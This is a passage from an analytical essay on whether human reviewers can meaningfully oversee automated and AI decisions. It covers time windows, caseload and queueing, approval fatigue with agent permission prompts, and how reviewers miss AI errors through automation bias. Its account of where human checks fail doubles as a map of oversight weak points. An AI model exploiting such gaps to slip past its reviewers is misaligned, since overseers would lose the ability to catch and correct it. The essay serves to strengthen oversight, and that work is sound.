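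The takeover times also leave out what drivers do after their first response. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, but the driver must still steer around the obstacle and settle the car. When Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended, the remaining buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, compared with a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The recommended windows were thus more than three times as long as the drivers' first response. The underlying studies used different criteria and recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, so this ratio shouldn't be applied to other jobs. But it shows that the time to a person's first click can greatly understate the time they need for review.

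Most of these experiments took place in simulators, and all of them assume that the person understands that they have to act. Volvo Cars tested that assumption on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). Drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle or a garbage bag that the drivers had to avoid themselves. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders to supervise had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, but neither prevented the crashes.

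Of the 76 drivers, 55 did not crash, so the window was probably long enough for someone who expected to intervene. The drivers who crashed had noticed the object but failed at the next step, because they expected the car to deal with it. A ratio above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a genuine decision, since the person may never begin the review. The danger is greater when the automation gives no signal. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied unannounced steering failures in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* and found that response times depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy the driver was. Their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

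### Patriot, Überlingen and Petrov

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Ten days later, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and killed its pilot.

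The crew could notice the alert and fire well within a minute, but in that time they could not get the information they needed to understand what they were looking at. On the evidence available, they were close to being deciders in name only. The time limit was also partly a result of the system's mistake, because it had classified a friendly aircraft on its way home as an incoming missile, which has to be shot down at once. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. When the same system supplies both the recommendation and the reason for hurrying, an assessor should work out how long the window would be if the recommendation were wrong.

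The Überlingen collision led to a different solution: taking the decision away from the person with too little time. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height over southern Germany. The one air traffic controller on duty was handling two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system and his telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other directly, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both planes descended, and 71 people died.

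International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This makes sense given the time ratio. A controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution and say it over the radio, and the pilot then has to hear it and act, while the onboard systems need only the pilot's response. The pilots still move the controls but, as with the benefits manager's rule for small claims, other people made the decision in advance, when they had time to think. The rule does not mean that controllers are too slow in general. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes ahead but could not get through by telephone, so better staffing and working equipment would have left much more of the window for a human decision.

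Stanislav Petrov's decision shows that a short window can sometimes be enough. In September 1983, a satellite warning system reported to the Soviet officer that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged the alarm to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Leins and Kaspersen's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Carnegie Council, 2021) puts his window at 30 minutes, which is roughly how long an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Petrov himself had less time than that, because his superiors would have needed some of it to respond.

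Petrov could decide quickly because he did not have to work out how the satellite data had gone wrong. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the warning system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, all of which took little time to consider. He was also free to report the attack as real, so he did decide what to tell his superiors, though not whether to launch. Still, he later said he had never been certain, and another officer might have followed procedure and reported an attack. His case supports measuring review time for the particular person and question, but it would be reckless to rely on every officer on duty judging as he did.

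Leins and Kaspersen contrast his 30 minutes with today's automated systems, which decide in milliseconds, and argue that a person on the loop can seldom do what he did. They are right about systems whose output takes effect immediately. In other settings, the decision window can be much longer than the computer's calculation time. A bank's system may score a loan application in milliseconds, for example, but the applicant may not need an answer for several days.

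### Whether machines can buy time

Machines can also improve the ratio, either by warning earlier, which lengthens the window, or by preparing the evidence, which shortens the review. In the bank example, a warning 90 seconds earlier would make the window 150 seconds and raise the ratio to 1.11. If the system instead gathered the relevant account history on one screen and cut the time needed to understand the case from 90 seconds to 25, the review would take 70 seconds and the ratio would be 0.86. With both changes, the ratio would be 2.14, and an employee could really decide.

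Prepared evidence helps only if the employee can trust it or can check it in less time than it saves. A summary by the system that recommends the block may omit the evidence against it, and opening the original records adds the 90 seconds back. Bainbridge argues that people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and she cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

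Earlier warnings may not always help. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget exceeds the time drivers need, then decline if the budget becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The curve is qualitative and still needs testing, but it is a reason to check whether people act on early warnings before counting the extra seconds as usable time.

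Automation can also use up the warning time by hiding a developing fault. Bainbridge notes that an automatic controller may keep compensating for a problem, so that no trend shows until the problem is beyond control. She therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and opposes "graceful degradation", in which performance declines gradually. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on military command systems, recommend graceful degradation, but they mean a system that clearly warns the operator while it compensates. Their example is an unmanned boat that adds engine power to hold its position against a strong current or a propeller fouled with seaweed. The operator should see at once that the power is rising and how fast, which may give them minutes to find the cause before the engine reaches its limit. Bainbridge,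 Cowen and Williams all want the operator to learn of the trouble while there is still time to deal with it.

The larger risk is that the organisation uses the time saved to act faster. Suppose the bank's managers see that employees now need only 70 seconds and cut the delay on transfers from 60 seconds to 20 to please customers. The ratio falls to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.44 before the improvement, even though each review takes half as long. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column, gives the military example of "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, which AI has compressed from hours to minutes or even seconds. The column questions how much control people can realistically exercise at that speed, even if they keep the final decision. Where rivals are competing on speed, commanders may feel that they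 have no choice. A bank has more freedom, and can keep the extra time for its reviewers by fixing a minimum delay that does not shrink when the software improves. An assessor should compare the ratio before and after the change, because the number of seconds saved does not show whether reviewers kept that time or the organisation used it to act faster.

A machine can sometimes buy time by taking a harmless holding action, such as freezing a transfer until an employee has read the file. For industrial plants, Bainbridge argues that if shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically, and people can investigate afterwards. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead, and operators may be able to buy some time with responses practised until they are automatic, provided they train often on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds and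 without warning, she sees no useful role for the operator and wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she concludes that the plant should not be built.

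## Volume: comparing the caseload with the capacity to review

A bank employee who needs 70 seconds to review a suspicious transfer, and has 150 seconds before the money leaves, has enough time to make a real decision. If ten alerts arrive together, the same employee can finish only two reviews in that time. An assessor therefore needs to know how many cases arrive together, as well as whether there is enough time to review one.

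### The volume constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and other institutions that must review AI-written material, puts the condition as an inequality:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of cases that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time needed per case at the required depth, and *C* is review capacity, the total reviewer time available in that period for reviews at that depth.

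Suppose the benefits office has three reviewers who each spend six hours a day reading claims (all figures for this office are invented). Together they have 1,080 minutes a day, enough for 180 claims if a proper review takes six minutes. If 600 claims arrive in a day, they have only 1.8 minutes for each, unless they ignore most of them and read the rest properly. They can no longer judge every claim they sign, even though the screen, the rules and their powers have not changed.

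All three quantities are easy to get wrong. According to Naito, review time includes reading, working out what kind of statement one is looking at, and the work that follows a judgement, such as drafting a reasoned refusal. It also varies with the size of the case. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes much less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. The caseload should include appeals and corrections that come back, and capacity should leave out meetings, training and the hours when reviewers are too tired to read carefully.

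Overload can be hard to notice from inside the office. Suppose 5% of the AI system's recommendations are wrong, and a six-minute review catches two errors in three, while a 1.8-minute review catches one in five. With 180 claims a day there are nine errors, and the reviewers catch six and miss three. With 600 claims there are 30 errors, and they catch six and miss 24. The manager sees six corrections a day either way. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which need not increase when undetected errors do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents work together, calls the condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

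### Waiting in the queue

An office can have enough capacity to review its caseload and still decide too late, because some cases arrive while the reviewer is busy and have to wait.

For one reviewer, the average wait follows from two facts. First, a case that arrives at a random moment finds, on average, *N* cases ahead of it, including the one under review. If each takes an average of *s* minutes, the wait *W* is *N* × *s*. Second, *N* equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends in the office, which is *W* + *s*. (Queueing theorists call this Little's law.) The arrival rate multiplied by *s* is the utilisation, ρ, the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. Putting the two facts together gives *W* = ρ × (*W* + *s*), and therefore

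*W* = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × *s*

This is the standard result for what queueing theorists call an M/M/1 queue. It assumes that arrivals are random and that review times vary a good deal, with many short reviews and a few long ones. For reviews that average six minutes, it gives these waits:

| Utilisation | Average wait (minutes) | Wait plus review (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 12 |
| 80% | 24 | 30 |
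| 90% | 54 | 60 |
| 95% | 114 | 120 |

At 90% utilisation, the reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day, but the average case waits 54 minutes. Under the same assumptions, about one case in twenty takes more than three hours from arrival to decision.

The decision window has to cover the wait as well as the review. With a 30-minute window and a six-minute review, the time ratio is 5 if the assessor counts only the review. Adding the 54-minute wait reduces it to 0.5, and most decisions come too late. Cases wait less when three reviewers share one queue than when each has a separate queue. At the same 90% utilisation, the standard formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of about 16 minutes for the shared queue. The office that receives exactly 180 claims a day has a utilisation of 100%, for which the formula has no finite answer. If arrivals are random, its backlog will tend to grow,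 so the inequality needs to leave some spare capacity. The wait matters most where the window is minutes or hours, and an hour's delay is harmless if claimants can wait three weeks for an answer.

The wait also depends on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that multiplies the result above by (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2, where *c* is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its average. In the M/M/1 case, *c* is 1 and the wait stays the same. If every review took exactly six minutes, *c* would be 0 and the wait would fall from 54 minutes to 27.

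An AI assistant can raise *c*, because most of its drafts need only a quick check but a missed error may take hours to repair later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulated examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but tasks still wait longer than they would without AI unless the workload would keep a manual team more than about 76% busy. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it.

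Above that point, the AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if it reduces total human time, including checking and expected repairs, and the team uses it for enough of the work. At the same 15% saving, a team whose manual workload is 110% of its capacity would have to use the AI for about 61% of its tasks to keep up. A team at 120% could not keep up even if it used the AI for every task. Because the drafts appear in seconds, either team might easily believe it had solved its problem.

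### How a congested reviewer chooses what to check

Bartolucci and Vivo also derive what a sensible reviewer does as the queue grows. In their model, the reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and decides how long to check it. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last and delays everything else in the queue. The best policy is to skip any draft whose estimated risk is below

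threshold = θ ÷ (κ × *K*)

where θ is the cost of the delay that checking causes, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and *K* is the harm done by an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ and so raises the threshold. More drafts go through unread, and the reviewer spends less time on the others.

In one calculation, they made risky drafts more common and kept the arrival rate the same. Reviewers had more to check, so the queue grew, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. By their formula, a draft with a 40% chance of containing an error would get about 40 minutes of checking before the change and about 6 after it. Reviewers would therefore spend less time on a risky draft when risky drafts were more common. This could happen often in practice, because busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, tend to bring the difficult cases too.

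Bartolucci and Vivo do not test this model on real reviewers. It also generously assumes that the reviewer can tell risky drafts from safe ones and cares about the full harm of a mistake. A reviewer whose employer scores them on speed has a reason to set the threshold higher. Still, the model bears on how organisations respond to careless checking, which they usually treat as a fault in the reviewer and address with training or reminders. If skipping drafts is the sensible response to a long queue, neither will do much while the queue remains.

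### What happens when time per case falls

The best field evidence comes from the United States patent office, where examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner is allotted for the same work by 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the data covered 1.4 million applications, and examiners at the senior grade GS-14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at GS-7.

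Because the study tracks the same people over time, the promotion of lenient examiners can't be the whole explanation. Promotion changes more than the hours, so time may not be the only cause, but the added experience should have made the extra patents better.

The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must grant it unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse. An examiner who runs out of time therefore grants the patent. More generally, lack of time pushes decisions towards whichever outcome takes the least work, and an assessor can find out in advance which outcome that is. For patents it is approval, but an organisation can also make refusal the easier option.

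ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed denials in batches. An algorithm first flagged claims for tests and procedures that were not on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50, so the average reflects batch signing rather than fast reading. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care.

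Comparing the caseload with the time available to review it is a check that doesn't rely on anyone's description of the process. According to a Cigna scorecard, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At six minutes each (an invented but modest figure), reviewing them would take 12,100 hours, or about 38 people working full time for two months. At 1.2 seconds each, it would take about 40 hours. If the scorecard is right, one doctor could not have read the files. The people who wrote the list of accepted procedures decided those claims, much as the benefits manager's rule decides the claims under £100, except that Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature.

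Time targets can have the same effect on reviewers who do open the file. A later report by the same outlets, reposted by the American doctors' group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards that allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before expensive treatment. Medical directors objected that this was too little time to review the cases properly.

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants, and that people with high scores became potential targets for assassination. Their sources were unnamed intelligence officers. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one of them said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that personnel often served only as a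 "rubber stamp". According to the summary in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands of civilian deaths* (Meyer, 2024), the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the army knew that the system was only 90% accurate. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people could have been on the list by mistake, and checking that each target was a man would have caught few of these mistakes.

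The army denied using any AI system to identify terrorists, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said, in a response quoted by The Conversation, that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. Meyer could not verify the officers' accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. But both accounts could be true, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described how long they took. An investigator with access could compare the two using staffing records. If an independent examination took 30 minutes (again an invented figure), 37,000 names would need 18,500 hours of analysts' time, and the records would show whether the army had spent close to that.

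### Approval prompts and AI-written code

AI agents create the same problem for ordinary users. An agent that asks permission before each action keeps its user in the loop, but each request is another case to review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) warns that too many prompts cause "approval fatigue", where users click "approve" by reflex, while too few may let the agent do damage that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds. The checks take 100 minutes a day, spread over 200 interruptions, and the agent waits during each one. Spending two seconds on each prompt would cut the total to under seven minutes, which would tempt most people, particularly after the first hundred harmless requests.

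AI-written code arrives in larger pieces. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before merging it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the payments company Stripe that it merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week after human review. If each review took 30 minutes, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be 650 hours a week, which is an hour each for 650 engineers or a full-time job for about 16. The number of merged requests does not show how many people share the reviewing or how many requests are still waiting, so it is evidence of volume but not of overload. An assessor would also need the size of the backlog, the hours reviewers spend and the number of people qualified to review. The number of qualified reviewers is often the tightest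 limit, because a few senior engineers may have to approve whatever everyone else's agents produce.

Hsu and colleagues propose classifying such systems by their approval logs rather than by how the software is configured. If a person is supposed to approve every material action, the log should show reviewers taking time over approvals, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If it shows consistently reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues move the system up a tier, to the one in which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it needs it. Like acceptance rates, the log is better at exposing a nominal decider than at confirming a genuine one. Approving a page of code in two seconds shows that nobody read it, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may simply have been away from the screen.

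### Whether more accurate AI lightens the load

Better AI leaves fewer errors to find, but it doesn't shorten a proper check, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which recommendations are wrong. Naito argues that the time spent on judgement tends to fall as accuracy improves, largely because people stop checking. Reviewers also stop checking in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. If the threshold for checking is an 11% chance of error and the AI improves until no draft looks more than 5% likely to be wrong, a sensible reviewer reads none of the drafts.

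The errors that remain are also harder to catch. Naito cites a 2005 study of visual search by Wolfe and colleagues, which found that people often miss items that rarely appear. The effect may not be as strong for reading claim files as for scanning images, but someone who has just seen 200 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. Naito also cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

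The objection is still partly right. In the office with 180 claims a day, 5% of recommendations were wrong, and the reviewers caught six errors a day and missed three. If the error rate falls to 1% and the reviewers, now less alert, miss two errors in three instead of one in three, they miss 1.2 of the 1.8 errors a day. Claimants are better off with 1.2 wrong decisions a day than with three. But the reviewers now correct about three decisions a week, down from 30, and the AI system in effect decides the rest. An organisation may reasonably prefer this result, as long as it does not describe the reviewers as the deciders.

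The benefit also depends on the volume staying the same. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives, while better screening halves the mistakes it makes per application. The agency still ends up with 1.5 times as many harmful approvals as before.

### Why hiring more reviewers may only buy time

The other obvious remedy is more reviewers. Naito shows how little this achieves if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. With 30% annual growth and constant capacity, the load is multiplied by 1.3 every year. An office that doubles its capacity is safe until the load has doubled too, and

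1.3^*t* = 2 gives *t* = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Growth would cancel out even a permanent 95% cut in the load after 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more. If the load grows 15% a year, the doubled capacity lasts about five years, which is why Naito favours limits on what enters the queue. Adding the same number of reviewers every year also fails eventually, because the load grows at a compound rate. The number of reviewers would have to grow by the same percentage as the load.

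Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis". The algebra is sound, but nobody has measured the workload at which review breaks down in a particular institution, and the 30% is only an example. Naito considers growth of 10 to 27% a year in total submissions plausible but not established while the use of AI spreads. Some individual increases are much larger. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output of preprints (papers posted before peer review) by 24 to 89%, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A single month's figure doesn't establish a trend, and there is no direct evidence on whether each submission also takes longer to review.

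The growth argument applies to institutions that must accept whatever outsiders send them. A hospital whose own doctors check AI-assisted diagnoses controls its caseload, and Naito accepts that hiring and training may keep pace there. The benefits office is in between, because the number of people who can claim is limited, but claimants with AI assistants may write longer claims and appeal more refusals. Its assessor should track the number of claims and the time each one needs, and estimate when the total review time will exceed 1,080 minutes a day.

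## Verifiability: whether the person can check the advice

Verifiability is how far a person can check advice without relying on the adviser's word. Suppose the benefits office hires enough reviewers to give every claim its full six minutes, and a clerk opens a file in which the AI system recommends refusal because the claimant earns too much. If the file contains payslips, the clerk can add them up. If it contains only the system's statement that the income is over the limit, the clerk cannot check that statement, even with an extra hour.

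### Ways of checking, strongest first

| Way of checking | In the benefits office | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or deterministic test | A program recalculates the entitlement from the payslips | The formula may not fit the case |
| Independent measurement | The clerk asks the employer what it paid | The employer's records may be wrong |
| Second expert | A colleague decides the claim without seeing the recommendation | The colleague may find the same claims hard |
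| The AI's explanation | The clerk reads the system's reasons | The reasons may be plausible and wrong |
| Track record | The system was right in 97% of last year's audited claims | Nobody knows which of today's claims are in the other 3% |

The checks that depend least on the AI come first. A deterministic test applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer every time. Ghanem prefers such tests, and mathematical proofs, to another AI's judgement, because a program that looks for memory errors does not share a language model's assumptions about the code. But a test catches only what its author wrote it to catch.

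The AI's explanation is one of the weaker ways to check its advice, because it comes from the AI itself, but it is more useful when it points to evidence. If the AI writes "Income over the limit, see the March payslip," the clerk can open the payslip and rely on that instead. A list of factors and their weights doesn't point the clerk to any record to check.

A track record helps an organisation decide whether to use a system and how many cases to audit, but it doesn't help a person check a particular claim. A clerk who relies on a 97% track record will approve every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

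### Why a check must cost less than the task

Even a strong check is useless if people skip it, and they have good reason to skip one that takes as long as the work itself. Let *D* be the time needed to decide a case from scratch, *V* the time needed to check the advice, and *p* the share of cases in which the check shows that the advice is wrong and the person has to start again. Using the advice saves time only if

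*V* + *p* × *D* < *D*

Suppose a claim takes 20 minutes to decide from scratch and the clerk finds the advice wrong 5% of the time (all invented figures). With a six-minute check, the average claim takes 7 minutes, including the time spent redoing the claims where the advice was wrong, which saves 13 minutes. If the only way to check is to decide the claim afresh, the average is 21 minutes, which is slower than working without the AI. The office could still accept the extra time to get a second opinion. Hospitals face the same choice when two radiologists read each scan, which improves accuracy but doubles the cost of reading. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, say that American hospitals have not widely adopted the practice because of that cost. An office that bought its system to save time is more likely to stop doing the check while leaving it in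 the written procedure.

Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a person's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not. In the same year, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of effort using mazes, which are hard to solve but easy to check if somebody has drawn the route. Their results fit *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, which says that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. So an assessor should time both the check and the unaided task. Checking arithmetic, citations or a route through a maze is far quicker than doing the task unaided. For a judgement such as whether a claimant's account of a separation is credible, there may be no quicker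 check than reading everything and forming a view.

Interviews with 12 regular users of AI suggest that people make this calculation informally. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that these users checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time and when the AI had been right before. One participant in the paper's later experiment accepted generated code because reproducing it independently would have taken too long.

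### When the reviewer and the AI fail on the same cases

An easy check that people do carry out can still miss most of the errors that matter. Suppose an AI system errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the two fail independently, 10% × 20% = 2% of cases end with an uncaught error. This calculation is valid only if the reviewer is as good at catching the AI's errors as at catching any others.

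Ghanem takes the correction from a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, who asked why separately written versions of a program so often fail on the same inputs. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the AI errs on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses an error there. If the reviewer's miss on a given case does not otherwise depend on the AI, the share of cases with an uncaught error is the average of *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) over all cases, which equals

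(average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors in the same cases where the AI tends to make them. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation was that some inputs are hard for everyone. This invented office shows the effect:

| | Ordinary claims | Unusual claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 80% | 20% | 100% |
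| AI's error rate | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Reviewer's miss rate for an error planted there | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Claims that end with an uncaught error | 0% | 30% | 6% |

The averages are still 10% and 20%, but 6% of claims end with an uncaught error instead of 2%. In 1,000 claims, that is 60 errors rather than 20. The coincident-failure ratio measures the gap:

ratio = observed escape rate ÷ (AI's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on planted errors)

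The ratio here is 6% ÷ 2% = 3. The AI's error rate cancels out, so the ratio also equals the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by their miss rate on independently planted errors, or 60% ÷ 20%. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is especially good at catching this AI's mistakes. If a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors, the ratio can't exceed 5, because at 5 they miss all of the AI's errors.

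A manager who tested this office only by planting errors evenly across claims would conclude that reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, when they catch only 40% of the AI's. Measuring the second rate requires a sample of the AI's own errors, found by a better method than the review being tested. Having experts decide 1,000 claims afresh would find about 100 such errors and take 333 hours at 20 minutes per claim. Ghanem advises measuring the ratio between the two catch rates separately for each type of error, with a margin of uncertainty, and repeating the measurement whenever the model changes. The planted errors also need to be realistic, because reviewers catch crude ones easily, which makes the ratio look worse than it is.

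Ghanem expects a person to have a lower ratio with an AI than another AI would, since people learn differently and from different material. But this depends on the setting. A system trained on the office's past decisions will have learned its clerks' habitual mistakes, which those clerks would find hard to notice.

### Automation bias

Reading the AI's answer can raise the ratio by drawing the reviewer towards the AI's mistake. This is a form of automation bias, which the AI Act expects overseers to stay alert to. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person wrongly follows the machine, as when a clerk refuses a valid claim on bad advice. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when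 a clerk misses a forged payslip.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of errors of commission by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got most of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the study doesn't show how often a working product would mislead radiologists.

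Another experiment produced the same figure, 45.5%, for a different measure. In a randomised crossover study, *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians each diagnose torn knee ligaments from MRI scans with and without AI. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This is a share of errors, so it doesn't show that clinicians did worse with the AI, which could have prevented more errors than it caused.

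The AI may also get worse while people are using it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial from *npj Digital Medicine* (November 2026). Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

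In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so any physician who answered correctly had rejected its answer. The physicians were therefore not simply obeying it, but most had not worked out that it had failed. The researchers also made the sounds and the visual display disagree at that stage, which may explain part of the drop. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. But a gradual decline would probably be harder to notice.

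People can catch particular errors in AI advice without improving on it overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combinations gained when the person was the better of the two and lost when the AI was. The best AI systems have improved a great deal since then, which if anything makes the AI the stronger partner in more tasks. Where the AI is stronger, an organisation could reasonably conclude that a reviewer would only reduce accuracy and let the system decide. If it keeps the reviewer, the benefit has to come from elsewhere, such as catching the rare cases where the AI is badly wrong, and the organisation should check that the reviewer does catch them.

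### Where checks break down

An experiment with coding agents shows at which step checking fails. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing the work over, they could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

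Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a check worked. Time spent was a better sign, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference.

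Lack of effort does not explain most of the failures. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory tests. In 23 of those they made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 they checked for a risk that followed from the task's requirements, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants misread the evidence in five cases, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

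In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with refunds, which requires understanding the task as well as the code. The benefits clerk needs the same kind of knowledge. Comparing the payslip dates with the claim period could expose a specific mistake, while rereading the AI's summary is a generic check.

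Visible failures made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is only suggestive. The share fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, which is firmer evidence that people can learn to check better, though practice with the tasks may account for some of the gain. Participants had seen their first-round results by then, and they checked about as often as before but chose more relevant tests. Results also varied by task, from 8% fixed in one to 75% in another, so the 39% is not a general rate for people who review code.

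Because the researchers planted the defects, the study measures a miss rate and not a coincident-failure ratio. Reviewers might do better or worse on mistakes that an agent makes on its own.

### Judging before seeing the advice

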